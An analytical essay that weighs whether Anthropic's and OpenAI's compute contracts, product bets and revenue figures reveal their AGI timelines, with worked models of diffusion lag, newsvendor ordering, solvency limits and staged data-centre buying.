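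The proceeds of the sale and the earlier cash total about $249 billion, three and a half times what Anthropic owes on its compute contracts in the twelve months from October 2026. An extra billion of revenue will therefore hardly change how much compute Anthropic can buy in 2027, but it will matter for the payments due later in the decade and for how investors value the company. PitchBook (2026) estimated before the public filing that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Buyers in November paid about 50% above that valuation. They are counting on sales after the date by which Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses" is as likely as not.

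OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. Constantin reports that it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling in early December to close a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year. We would expect this trouble if revenue persuades investors, although they may simply have thought the price too high. OpenAI can argue much more plausibly than Anthropic that it needs every product that makes money.

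### Coding tools

AI coding tools are the easiest products to defend. Customers can start using them within days and pay as they go. The investment firm InterCapital lists software engineering as the largest single use among Anthropic's customers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, up from roughly $9 billion when the year began. Even if only half of that increase came from coding, coding would have added about $19 billion in annual run-rate revenue in five months.

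A developer that expected AGI soon would also want these coding tools for itself. Amodei said that AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic by early 2026, though he called this a weak measure of how much the work had sped up. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus. The company would train good coding models for this purpose even if it had no customers, so it would incur most of the product's cost anyway.

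Customers still compete with researchers for chips, and under Amodei's model, a very successful coding product could slow research in the year it succeeds. The slowdown is worth accepting if the revenue lets the developer buy much more compute the next year. But selling coding tools, like selling subscriptions, is almost no evidence of what a company believes about AGI timelines.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

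OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Sam Altman had once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the ad business reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue in under 200 days. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put run-rate revenue from ads at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November.

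The last figure extrapolates from the busiest shopping days of the year, so $2 billion is probably the better estimate. That is about 4% of OpenAI's revenue. If the run rate climbed steadily between the published figures, the advertisements had brought in only roughly $0.6 billion in total by late November, or about five days of OpenAI's cash burn. The growth may not last. In August, advertising agencies were saying they saw no results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

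OpenAI has not published the costs of its advertising business, and the payback time depends on which costs are counted. If OpenAI would offer free ChatGPT anyway, advertising has to cover only the software, the sales staff and a little compute. If these cost $500 million to set up, and half of the revenue remains after running costs, then revenue of $2 billion a year would recover the setup cost in six months. But OpenAI describes the free tier as "advertising-supported", which suggests that advertising should also help to pay for serving the people who see it. If a billion free users cost $5 each per year, serving them would cost $5 billion a year, which advertising at its current size would never cover.

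On the narrower count, advertising passes the test for someone who expects AGI in 2029, although it adds little to the compute OpenAI can buy. It fails on Altman's estimate that OpenAI would declare AGI by December 2026, because a new data centre partly funded by advertising would open in 2027 at the earliest. Altman may have had a later date in mind when the advertisements started, and OpenAI would still want compute after declaring AGI.

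Advertising could add more to OpenAI's valuation than to its revenue, but the company would receive only a small part of that increase as cash. The valuation it was seeking is about 25 times its annual revenue, so $2 billion of advertising revenue might add $50 billion. OpenAI was selling only 1.6% of the company, so selling the same share at the higher valuation would raise an extra $0.8 billion.

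OpenAI probably needs money if it is turning to what Altman called a last resort. But it would need money whether or not he expects AGI soon, so none of this is much evidence about AGI.

### Consumer devices

OpenAI's plan to sell its own device is much harder to justify as a way to fund compute. In May 2025 it agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. In a February 2026 court filing, OpenAI said it would not ship its first device before the end of February 2027.

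If each device earned $100 after costs, OpenAI would have to sell 65 million of them to recover the purchase price alone. Apple took about three years to sell that many iPhones. If OpenAI's device sold at the same rate, the company would break even in 2030 at the earliest, and turning the money into a working data centre would take another year or two. Subscriptions sold with the device could shorten this, but not by enough. Apple sold about 6 million iPhones in the first year, and at that pace each device would have to earn more than $1,000 for OpenAI to recover the purchase price within a year.

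Paying in shares saved OpenAI cash. But it could have sold those shares to investors and spent the money on chips, so the purchase still reduced how much compute it could buy. Someone who expects AGI soon might want the device for other reasons, such as a link to users that does not run through Apple or Google. How strong those reasons are depends on what the link will be worth once AGI exists.

### Brockman's memo on "time-discounted revenue"

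On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's most important measure would now be "time-discounted revenue", according to Constantin's summary of a report by Bloomberg, which saw the memo. He told them to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to stop pursuing proxies such as weekly users, which still have to be converted into revenue. He also told them to plan about six months ahead instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI".

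Discounted at 8% a year, a dollar due in two years is worth 86 cents today, which is little reason to give up two-year projects. Someone who saw a 50% chance that AGI would make today's products worthless within two years would value that dollar at only 43 cents. One would therefore expect a company that believed in a short timeline to discount future revenue steeply.

It is also what one would expect from a company that is short of cash and about to sell shares, so it is very weak evidence of belief in AGI. Brockman's stated reason was that OpenAI would face more scrutiny of its business figures once it was public, which would be true with or without AGI. The memo came out on the day the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue target.

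The memo makes OpenAI's compute contracts look riskier. Brockman wants quick revenue, which could help pay for them, but one contract, with Amazon, lasts eight years. If two years is too far ahead to plan a product, OpenAI can have little idea what it will be selling when most of those payments are due.

Brockman made an exception for long-term bets such as using AI to develop drugs. A new drug usually takes around a decade to reach patients, so even if AI halved that time, the drug's sales couldn't pay for the compute that leads to AGI in 2029. The same is true of OpenAI's device and of a data centre that opens in 2028 and takes four years to pay back. Someone with a short timeline would pay for these only if they expected the returns to come after AGI arrives.

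## The delay between reaching AGI and earning from it

How soon those returns would come depends on the diffusion lag, the time between a capability existing and its bringing in large revenue. The claim that AGI may be slow to earn money comes down to a sum:

date of large revenue = date of AGI + diffusion lag

Lenders and suppliers care about when the money will arrive, which depends on both the date of AGI and the lag before it earns revenue. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and a five-year lag should buy compute about as cautiously as someone who expects AGI in 2032 and a one-year lag, because both expect the revenue in 2033.

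### Amodei's estimate

Amodei relied on this calculation when Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. He was fairly confident about when the technology would arrive, but less sure how long after that trillions of dollars in revenue would start coming in. He thought it could take one or two years, or possibly five, though he was sceptical that it would take that long.

Amodei can't expect both trillions in AI revenue before 2030 and a five-year lag. In his slow case, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, when industry revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later. A five-year lag from 2028 would end in 2033. He seems to expect a lag of one to two years and to treat five years as a bad case that he wants Anthropic to survive.

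Amodei explained the lag mostly by the difficulty of selling to large companies. An individual developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at once. At a large company, the lawyers have to approve it and the security team has to check it. Someone has to convince the executives that it is worth, say, $50 million, and the executives then have to explain it to managers two levels down and work out how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Old software may need rewriting too. Amodei said that large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but still many months later than start-ups.

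Medicine takes longer because, even if AI could invent a cure for every disease, companies would have to manufacture the drugs and regulators would have to approve them. Amodei pointed out that Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio about fifty years after a vaccine was developed. He would add another year or two for robots.

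The lag also implies a growth rate. Suppose the industry earns $200 billion a year when AGI arrives, and count $2 trillion a year as large revenue. If revenue multiplies by g each year, then

lag = log(2,000 / 200) / log g

| Growth in revenue after AGI | Lag in years |
|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1.0 |
| Fivefold a year | 1.4 |
| Threefold a year | 2.1 |
| Twofold a year | 3.3 |
| 58% a year | 5.0 |
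| 39% a year | 7.0 |

Amodei thought AGI might let revenue grow three- to fivefold a year, or even tenfold, from a base of hundreds of billions. At those rates, revenue would grow tenfold in about one to two years, which is the lag he estimated. For that to take seven years, growth would have to drop to 39% a year. Anthropic's revenue was still growing far faster than that in 2026. By the third quarter it was running at $68 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. OpenAI's revenue, however, had stalled by December. Anyone who expects a long lag has to explain why revenue from AGI would grow more slowly than Anthropic's revenue is growing now.

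### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think the economic effects of AI will take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws and reorganised companies. A laboratory can greatly speed up invention without speeding up the other stages much.

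The main precedent cited for this delay is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors and generators barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-software company Epic, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only after suspecting an infection. Hospitals that know of such failures have good reason to test the next tool slowly.

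In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) agreed that AGI is already here in one sense, because existing models could transform the economy once people removed the obstacles to using them. He expected this transformation to take a couple of decades and did not expect any new model to bring it about. On this view, the date of AGI hardly affects when companies earn from it, because almost all of the delay is diffusion lag.

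One obstacle Narayanan identifies is reliability. An AI agent with a 70% success rate might consistently succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can assign it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which would make it close to useless without supervision. Narayanan's team found that agents' accuracy had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

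The electricity precedent is weaker evidence than it seems about when AI developers will earn money. It concerns the productivity of the factories that bought electricity, but power companies could collect payment even from factories whose layouts made poor use of it. AI developers likewise charge for use, whether or not the customer has learned to benefit from it.

Anthropic's growth doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor either. Its revenue and OpenAI's together come to about $118 billion a year, or 0.24% of the $50 trillion that people earn in wages. Revenue can grow very fast from such a small base while most of the economy stays the same. Revenue of $2 trillion would equal 4% of wages, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automating a task usually makes it much cheaper. If AI work cost a tenth as much as human work, AI would have to do work for which people now earn $20 trillion, or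 40% of all wages, to bring in $2 trillion. Lower prices would also increase demand, so the true share would be lower, but AI would still have to spread well beyond software.

### What coding tools have done so far

Software developers adopted AI early, so their experience should show how much of a gain in one task reaches the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

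Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. Four app marketplaces had more new apps but showed no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

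This is roughly what you would expect if AI speeds up only part of the job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly, the same people could finish at most 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as much work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer within a year. The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limit on what developers could spend on AI, but it came close to the target only in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more, but there was little gain in old code. Each reviewer handled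 about twice as many changes, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment, although the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

Even a willing customer with plenty of money took most of a year, which supports a lag of about a year for software companies and a longer one for companies with old systems and less enthusiasm. But the customer was already paying for Claude Code during those months, so Anthropic's lag was shorter than its customer's.

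The two studies disagree about why the gains from coding agents have grown. Demirer and colleagues mainly credit better models, because the gains of early Claude Code users jumped when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The study by He and colleagues found that gains built up with each developer's own use, with no clear extra gain after new models came out. AGI should raise output soon after it arrives if the gains come mainly from better models, but the increase will take longer if people have to learn by using the tools. He and colleagues could not see which model a developer was using, so their evidence against the effect of better models is weaker than Demirer and colleagues' evidence for it.

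Both studies probably overstate the lag for AGI, because reviewing code and planning releases are intellectual work, which AGI could do by definition. The remaining delay would be the time people take to trust it, and some companies don't wait for that. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code. In areas such as medicine, the law may not allow companies to skip human review.

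### Customers who wait for a better model

Fast progress can itself make customers hesitate. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI fully now, wait a year, or run a small pilot and then decide. Its yearly surplus is its skill at using AI multiplied by the AI's capability. A company that deploys now pays a large upfront cost and benefits from only part of any later improvement, because it has built its systems around the older AI.

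In Tewari's illustration, the company's skill is 0.8, AI capability is 1 now and 1.8 on average next year, and full deployment costs 2. Deploying now raises the company's skill by 0.2, and its systems capture 20% of the improvement in AI. With next year's surplus discounted by 5%, the value of deploying now is

0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.0 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = −0.10

Waiting is worth 0.01 and a pilot 0.12, so the company runs a pilot. The pilot becomes more attractive if the company expects AI capability to reach 2.4 instead of 1.8. Its value rises to 0.73, while the value of deploying now rises to only 0.02. But if the company's systems could capture 80% of the improvement in the 1.8 case, deploying now would be worth 0.36, more than the pilot.

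The numbers are invented, and Tewari works for a venture capital firm that deals in this market. Still, the model gives a reason revenue might lag while everyone expects AGI and then rise quickly once it arrives, because customers would already have run their pilots. It applies better to a bank rebuilding its loan department around AI than to a developer using Claude Code, who can switch to a new model in minutes.

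### Whether AGI needs customers

Patel told Amodei that diffusion was "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. He argued that replacing people with AI should be easier than hiring people, which companies do all the time even though it is slow and risky. An AI worker could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with every copy of itself. Once a company had tested one copy, it could hire as many more as it liked, knowing what it would get.

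He then argued that AGI wouldn't have to wait for slow customers. If JPMorgan or the drug maker Moderna didn't want the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies. If clinical trials held up their drugs, perhaps for a year, better drugs would at least fail less often. An AI developer could also put the geniuses to work on AI research. Amodei did not dispute that they could start companies, but he asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would gain much more than $300 billion, and then returned to the risk of bankruptcy.

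A company founded by AGI could avoid procurement delays, but it would still need buyers. In app marketplaces, AI has helped developers make more apps without increasing people's use of new apps. Trading in financial markets might earn money sooner because it needs no sales staff, though profits would shrink as more traders used equally good AI. Legally, a person or an existing company would have to own the new business and be responsible for what it did, and licensed professions could exclude it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions bans on legal advice from AI. Narayanan thinks governments should prevent AI systems from owning and running companies.

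Drugs are the hardest case for Patel's argument. Narayanan says that trials of medical treatments often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. If AGI raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to nine in ten, a company would get nine times as many approved drugs from the same number of trials, but would still have to watch patients for as long as the disease required. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are a bottleneck but want researchers to ask how to speed them up, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. If regulators agreed to such changes, part of the delay would disappear, though probably not by 2029.

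AI research is Patel's strongest example, because an AI developer can use AGI for it without asking anyone's permission. AI research is already a large use of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, though Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models sped up the company's overall progress by only 15% to 20%. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected papers that AI agents had written on open-ended research problems, but this result concerns the agents of 2026 and is weak evidence about AGI.

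Patel is right that slow customers would not leave AGI idle, but research doesn't bring in the money to pay for a data centre, so investors would have to fund the compute until revenue arrived. They probably would, given what they paid for Anthropic's shares before AGI existed.

### What the two men mean by AGI

Patel suspected that he and Amodei meant different things by a "country of geniuses". He meant something like human geniuses, who learn on the job and can start a company without detailed instructions. He doubted that AI would change the world much until it could learn this way. Amodei thought existing methods, in which a model learns from training and from what it reads during a task, might be enough to produce the country of geniuses and would at least bring in trillions. He also thought there was a good chance of solving on-the-job learning within a year or two.

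How much of the wait for large revenue counts as lag depends on how AGI is defined. Getting a new tool through security review, rewriting old software and training staff are largely intellectual work, so a system that can't do them is not yet AGI in the ordinary sense. A looser definition makes the date of AGI earlier and lengthens the lag by the same amount, but doesn't change the date of large revenue. In an extreme version of this, Narayanan accepts that AGI may have arrived already and still expects a wait of decades.

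A leader can use either definition of AGI but has to use it consistently. If they announce a system that can do whatever a Nobel laureate can do, they should not then blame low revenue on its inability to work in an office.

### AGI in 2028, with three different lags

Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2028 and a developer's contract for computing capacity begins the same day, at $1 billion a year. The capacity earns 60% of its cost until large revenue arrives, and twice its cost after that. The table shows the present value of the contract's profit, discounted at 8% a year.

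| Contract length | Lag of 1 year (revenue from 2029) | Lag of 3 years (revenue from 2031) | Lag of 7 years (revenue from 2035) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $0.5 billion | −$0.7 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| 5 years | $2.7 billion | $0.4 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| 10 years | $5.4 billion | $3.1 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| 20 years | $8.5 billion | $6.2 billion | $2.5 billion |

With a one-year lag, all four contracts make money. With a three-year lag, the two-year contract loses money and a five-year chip lease is barely profitable. With a seven-year lag, only contracts longer than about eleven years are profitable. A long lag therefore makes the twenty-year power contracts that critics find strange easier to justify than the five-year chip leases. If the lag were five years, as in Amodei's bad case, a five-year lease would end just as the earnings began.

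The twenty-year contract does well partly because the example assumes that the capacity keeps earning twice its cost until 2047, which may be far too generous. Even then, a buyer who is sure of a seven-year lag would do better to start paying in 2035, which would avoid $2.1 billion of losses. Signing for 2028 makes sense only if the power or the site won't be available later, or if the buyer thinks revenue may come sooner.

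Amodei forecasts a lag of one to two years, and with a lag that short, the example supports buying a great deal of compute. His forecast therefore doesn't explain Anthropic's restraint. To defend it, he has to appeal to the possibility of a five-year lag, which he considers unlikely, so his defence depends on how a buyer should plan when the revenue date is uncertain.

### What a long lag costs the forecasters

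The obstacles that delay revenue from AI also delay upheaval. If a company needs three years to get AI through its security checks, retrain its staff and change how it works, it can't replace most of those staff in the first year. Leaders who justify modest spending by citing a seven-year lag must expect AI revenue to grow by about 39% a year after AGI, which would be fast for most industries but is far slower than Anthropic's growth before AGI. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their warnings about jobs, or with the prediction that a century of progress will fit into the next few years, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to many AI chief executives.

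A leader could avoid this conflict by saying that AI will spread quickly but at low prices, so that customers and the public gain far more than the companies that sell it. Amodei allows for something like this in medicine, where he wonders how drug companies and AI companies would split the value of curing diseases. If prices were low, upheaval could come well before large revenue. But faster procurement and shorter drug trials would not fix low prices, and an AI developer with twenty years of payments to make could not assume that its revenue was only delayed.

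## Uncertainty about the date and the risk of bankruptcy

An AI developer has to order compute before it knows when the revenue will come. Amodei said at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025 that data centres take one to two years to build, so Anthropic was already deciding how much compute it would need in 2027 (Sources, *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*). Global Data Center Hub gives a similar lead time of 12 to 18 months, based on the prospectus.

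Amodei gave roughly even odds of a "country of geniuses" by February 2029, and large revenue would come some time later because of the diffusion lag. A company that ordered compute as if 2029 were certain would therefore have about a 50% chance of getting its capacity too early. If demand came a year later than planned, the company would owe a year of payments without the revenue to meet them, whereas if demand came a year early, it would only have to turn customers away.

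### Amodei's trillion-dollar example

Anthropic entered 2026 with about $10 billion of run-rate revenue, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Amodei told Patel that two more years of tenfold growth would take it to $100 billion and then to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. It could therefore order $1 trillion of compute a year from then on, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $10 billion × 5 × 5 = $250 billion, and Anthropic's annual compute bill would be four times its revenue. Amodei said even $800 billion of revenue would leave it bankrupt.

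The $800 billion case assumes that Anthropic would spend its whole forecast revenue on compute, which is odd because it would then only break even if everything went right. In Amodei's model of a profitable year, compute costs two thirds of revenue, so a company that expected $1 trillion in revenue would order $667 billion of compute. The table compares the two orders, ignoring all other costs.

| Revenue at the end of 2027 | Yearly profit with a $1 trillion order | Yearly profit with a $667 billion order |
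|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (tenfold growth) | None | $333 billion |
| $800 billion | −$200 billion | $133 billion |
| $250 billion (fivefold growth) | −$750 billion | −$417 billion |
| $100 billion (a year behind tenfold growth) | −$900 billion | −$567 billion |

With the smaller order, the company survives a 20% shortfall but is still ruined if growth is only fivefold. Anthropic's cash after its November share sale, about $249 billion, would cover a loss of $417 billion a year for only seven months. In the last row, Anthropic correctly predicts tenfold growth but gets the date wrong by one year, and it would still have to find $567 billion to get through that year.

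Amodei concluded that Anthropic should buy enough compute to support hundreds of billions in revenue, not trillions. He accepted that the company would miss some sales if revenue kept growing tenfold.

### How much to order when demand is uncertain

Operations researchers have a standard rule for this kind of decision. They call it the newsvendor rule, after a newspaper seller who buys the day's papers in the morning and can't return the unsold ones. Suppose a unit of compute costs 1 and earns r if customers want it. One more unit is worth ordering as long as

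r × (probability that demand exceeds the order) > 1

The buyer should stop when the two sides are equal. At that point, the probability that demand is no larger than the order is (r − 1) / r. If r is 2, the buyer orders the median of forecast demand. If r is 3, it orders the 67th percentile, because a missing unit costs 2 in lost profit and an unsold one costs 1.

The value of r for an AI developer isn't obvious. Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar of compute in the third quarter of 2026, which would put its order at the 42nd percentile. But much of that compute went to research. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion. That makes r about 6.8 and puts the order at the 85th percentile, though costs such as sales staff would lower both.

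Unsold compute also has some value, because researchers can use it to train models. If a spare unit is worth s to them, the order rises to the (r − 1) / (r − s) quantile. With r at 3, that is the 80th percentile if s is 0.5 and the 95th if s is 0.9. A developer that thinks more research would bring AGI sooner should set s high. So the newsvendor rule on its own supports Patel's view that someone who expects AGI soon should buy aggressively.

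### Planning for the worst outcome in ten

The newsvendor rule maximises average profit, but a company that goes bankrupt in a bad year won't survive to earn that average. Amodei said at DealBook that Anthropic wanted to buy an amount it was confident about "even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning that only a tenth of outcomes would be worse. This is a solvency limit, which requires the company to still be able to pay its bills in a chosen bad case.

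A toy example with invented probabilities shows how much the limit reduces the company's compute purchase. Suppose demand at the end of 2027, measured in revenue, follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve). The 10th percentile is $62.5 billion, the median $250 billion and the 90th percentile $1 trillion. Starting from $10 billion, reaching these levels means multiplying revenue by 2.5, 5 and 10 each year, respectively. Each dollar of compute supports up to three dollars of revenue, and the company has no other costs and no savings.

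| Yearly compute order | Chance that revenue does not cover it | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 90% | −$570 billion |
| $133 billion (newsvendor rule) | 28% | $116 billion |
| $62.5 billion (solvency limit) | 10% | $91 billion |

The solvency limit cuts the order by more than half but average profit by only about a fifth, because the company gives up the compute it is least likely to sell. The $1 trillion order loses money on average, so a company could refuse it even if it weren't especially worried about bankruptcy.

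A company with more savings can safely order more compute, but a longer contract reduces how much it can add each year. A company with $100 billion to spare could order another $100 billion of compute on a one-year contract. On a five-year contract it could add only $20 billion a year, because the bad case might last all five years.

Profits from other businesses also loosen the limit. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports capital spending plans for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Google's parent Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. These companies could pay for idle data centres with earnings from shopping, search and social media, so they can spend more than Anthropic on the same forecast, or even a later one. This helps explain why companies with earlier forecasts don't necessarily spend more.

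### A rough test of Anthropic's contracts

Amodei has not published his tenth-percentile forecast, but Anthropic's contracts can still be tested against a bad case. Cape Fear Advisors extrapolated the company's revenue for the four quarters from October 2026 in two ways. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter, it comes to $193.6 billion. If growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters, when it fell from 144% to 47%, revenue comes to $81.7 billion.

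On the slow path, revenue levels off at about $84 billion a year. If it stayed there until the end of 2030 and non-compute costs remained at 27% of revenue, Anthropic would have about $61 billion a year to spend on compute. It owes $70.7 billion for compute in the first year and about $117 billion a year after that until the end of 2030, so its cash would fall from $249 billion to about $55 billion. After 2030, the payments it has already committed to average about $30 billion a year, which it could meet from revenue.

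In this case, the payments most likely to bankrupt Anthropic are those due between late 2027 and 2030. The payments due in the 2030s and 2040s, which critics find strangest, are a smaller danger.

Anthropic passes only narrowly. A developer that stopped growing would probably also have to cut prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts already reduced revenue growth by about $600 million in that quarter. Anthropic also signed nearly all of these contracts before its November share sale. Without the $117.6 billion it raised that month, it would run out of cash in late 2029.

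At DealBook, Amodei warned that a company could overextend itself if its deals required it to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's own contracts now mean it must make about $160 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030 to break even, on the same assumption about other costs.

Anthropic is trying to make its revenue more certain. Kahn reports that it offers customers lower prices if they commit to a minimum spend in multi-year contracts that they can't cancel. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, which is only 15% of what it owes in the year from October.

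### Waiting, and buying in stages

In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the chance to make an irreversible investment to a financial option. A company that invests now gives up the chance to learn more first, and the value of that chance, called the option value of waiting, is part of the investment's cost. An investment that looks profitable on average may therefore be a mistake if the company could wait.

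Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion, of which $30 billion is for the buildings and $70 billion for the chips. There is a 50% chance that large AI revenue comes early and the data centre is worth $250 billion. Otherwise the revenue comes late and it is worth $20 billion. The company will find out which in a year. The table gives the profit from three plans, discounted to today at 8%.

| Plan | Revenue comes early | Revenue comes late | Average |
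|---|---|---|---|
| Buy everything now | $150 billion | −$80 billion | $35 billion |
| Buy the buildings now, and the chips in a year if revenue comes early | $155 billion | −$30 billion | $63 billion |
| Wait a year, then buy everything if revenue comes early | $139 billion, less the cost of opening late | None | $69 billion, less half the cost of opening late |

Waiting is better than buying everything now unless opening late would cost more than about $69 billion. Buying in stages doesn't delay the opening, because the chips can arrive when the buildings are ready. Buying in stages is better than waiting if opening late would cost more than about $14 billion.

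Someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to wait, because they expect to learn a lot in the next year, but they would also lose more by being a year late. Buying in stages is attractive to them because it gives them most of the information while avoiding most of the delay.

Anthropic buys in roughly this way. Global Data Center Hub reports that the company secures data-centre capacity early and delays the larger spending on chips, and Cape Fear Advisors quotes it as waiting "until our specific compute needs are more certain." Financing figures from Epoch AI suggest that the example's split is realistic, with $34.5 billion for one batch of chips and about $15.2 billion of debt for buildings. Anthropic can run its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can also delay choosing a supplier. But it has already signed for $125.2 billion of chip rent.

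Staged buying helps explain how critics can accuse Anthropic both of committing for too long and of buying too little. Anthropic has to secure buildings and power first, and these last for decades. It postpones buying chips, which are the bigger expense. Halfway through, it would therefore have twenty-year contracts and surprisingly few chips.

### What short-term compute cost Anthropic

A company that orders too little compute can try to buy more at short notice. Amodei said at DealBook that he did not know whether Anthropic's 2026 revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion, and by the third quarter its revenue was running at $68 billion a year. To keep up, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term compute that quarter, about half of its compute bill.

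Anthropic disclosed that this compute cost "significantly more" than its multi-year supply, but not how much more. Its figures allow two rough estimates of the premium. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, which Anthropic blamed mainly on short-term compute. Four percentage points of revenue is about $0.7 billion. If that was the extra cost, Anthropic paid about 16% more than it would have under long contracts. The second estimate uses the compute bill, which rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Had it stayed at 48 cents, Anthropic would have saved $1.7 billion, which implies a premium of about 50%.

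Anthropic's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter followed a $974 million operating profit in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On either estimate of the premium, Anthropic would have made an operating profit if it had ordered the same compute in advance. But without the extra compute, it would probably have had to turn customers away. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter, while the compute bill rose by $4.3 billion.

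If short-term compute is always for sale, the ordering rule changes because a company that runs out pays a premium instead of losing a sale. If short-term compute costs k times as much as compute on a long contract, the company should sign long contracts only up to the (k − 1) / k quantile of demand. That is the 33rd percentile at a 50% premium and the 14th at a 16% premium. Even a company with no fear of bankruptcy might then order almost as cautiously as Amodei does.

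Someone who expects AGI soon may be unable to buy short-term compute when it matters most. Anthropic may depend heavily on one seller. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for $5.03 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, almost exactly what Anthropic spent on short-term compute. From early 2027, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell compute to Anthropic, but they compete with it, and Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own needs first.

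If AGI arrived, every developer would want more compute at the same time. If the short-term price rose to four times the long-term price, a company following the rule would sign long contracts up to the 75th percentile. Someone with a short timeline should therefore rely less on short-term compute than a sceptic does. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open, but it would want to do so whatever its timeline, because long-term capacity is cheaper.

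### OpenAI's revenue shortfall

OpenAI had the opposite problem in late 2026, when its run-rate revenue stalled for two months near $50 billion, about 20% below target. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) attributes the stall partly to the poor reception of the company's latest model.

*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. Four more quarters at that pace would have taken it to about $250 billion. Someone ordering compute for late 2027 could have defended a forecast of $250 billion in September and one of $50 billion in December. Outsiders had even less information. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put annualised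 revenue at $50 billion, about $20 billion below earlier reports.

A developer can be right about when AGI will arrive and still lose its customers to a rival with a better model. That risk is a reason for caution regardless of how soon its leaders expect AGI.

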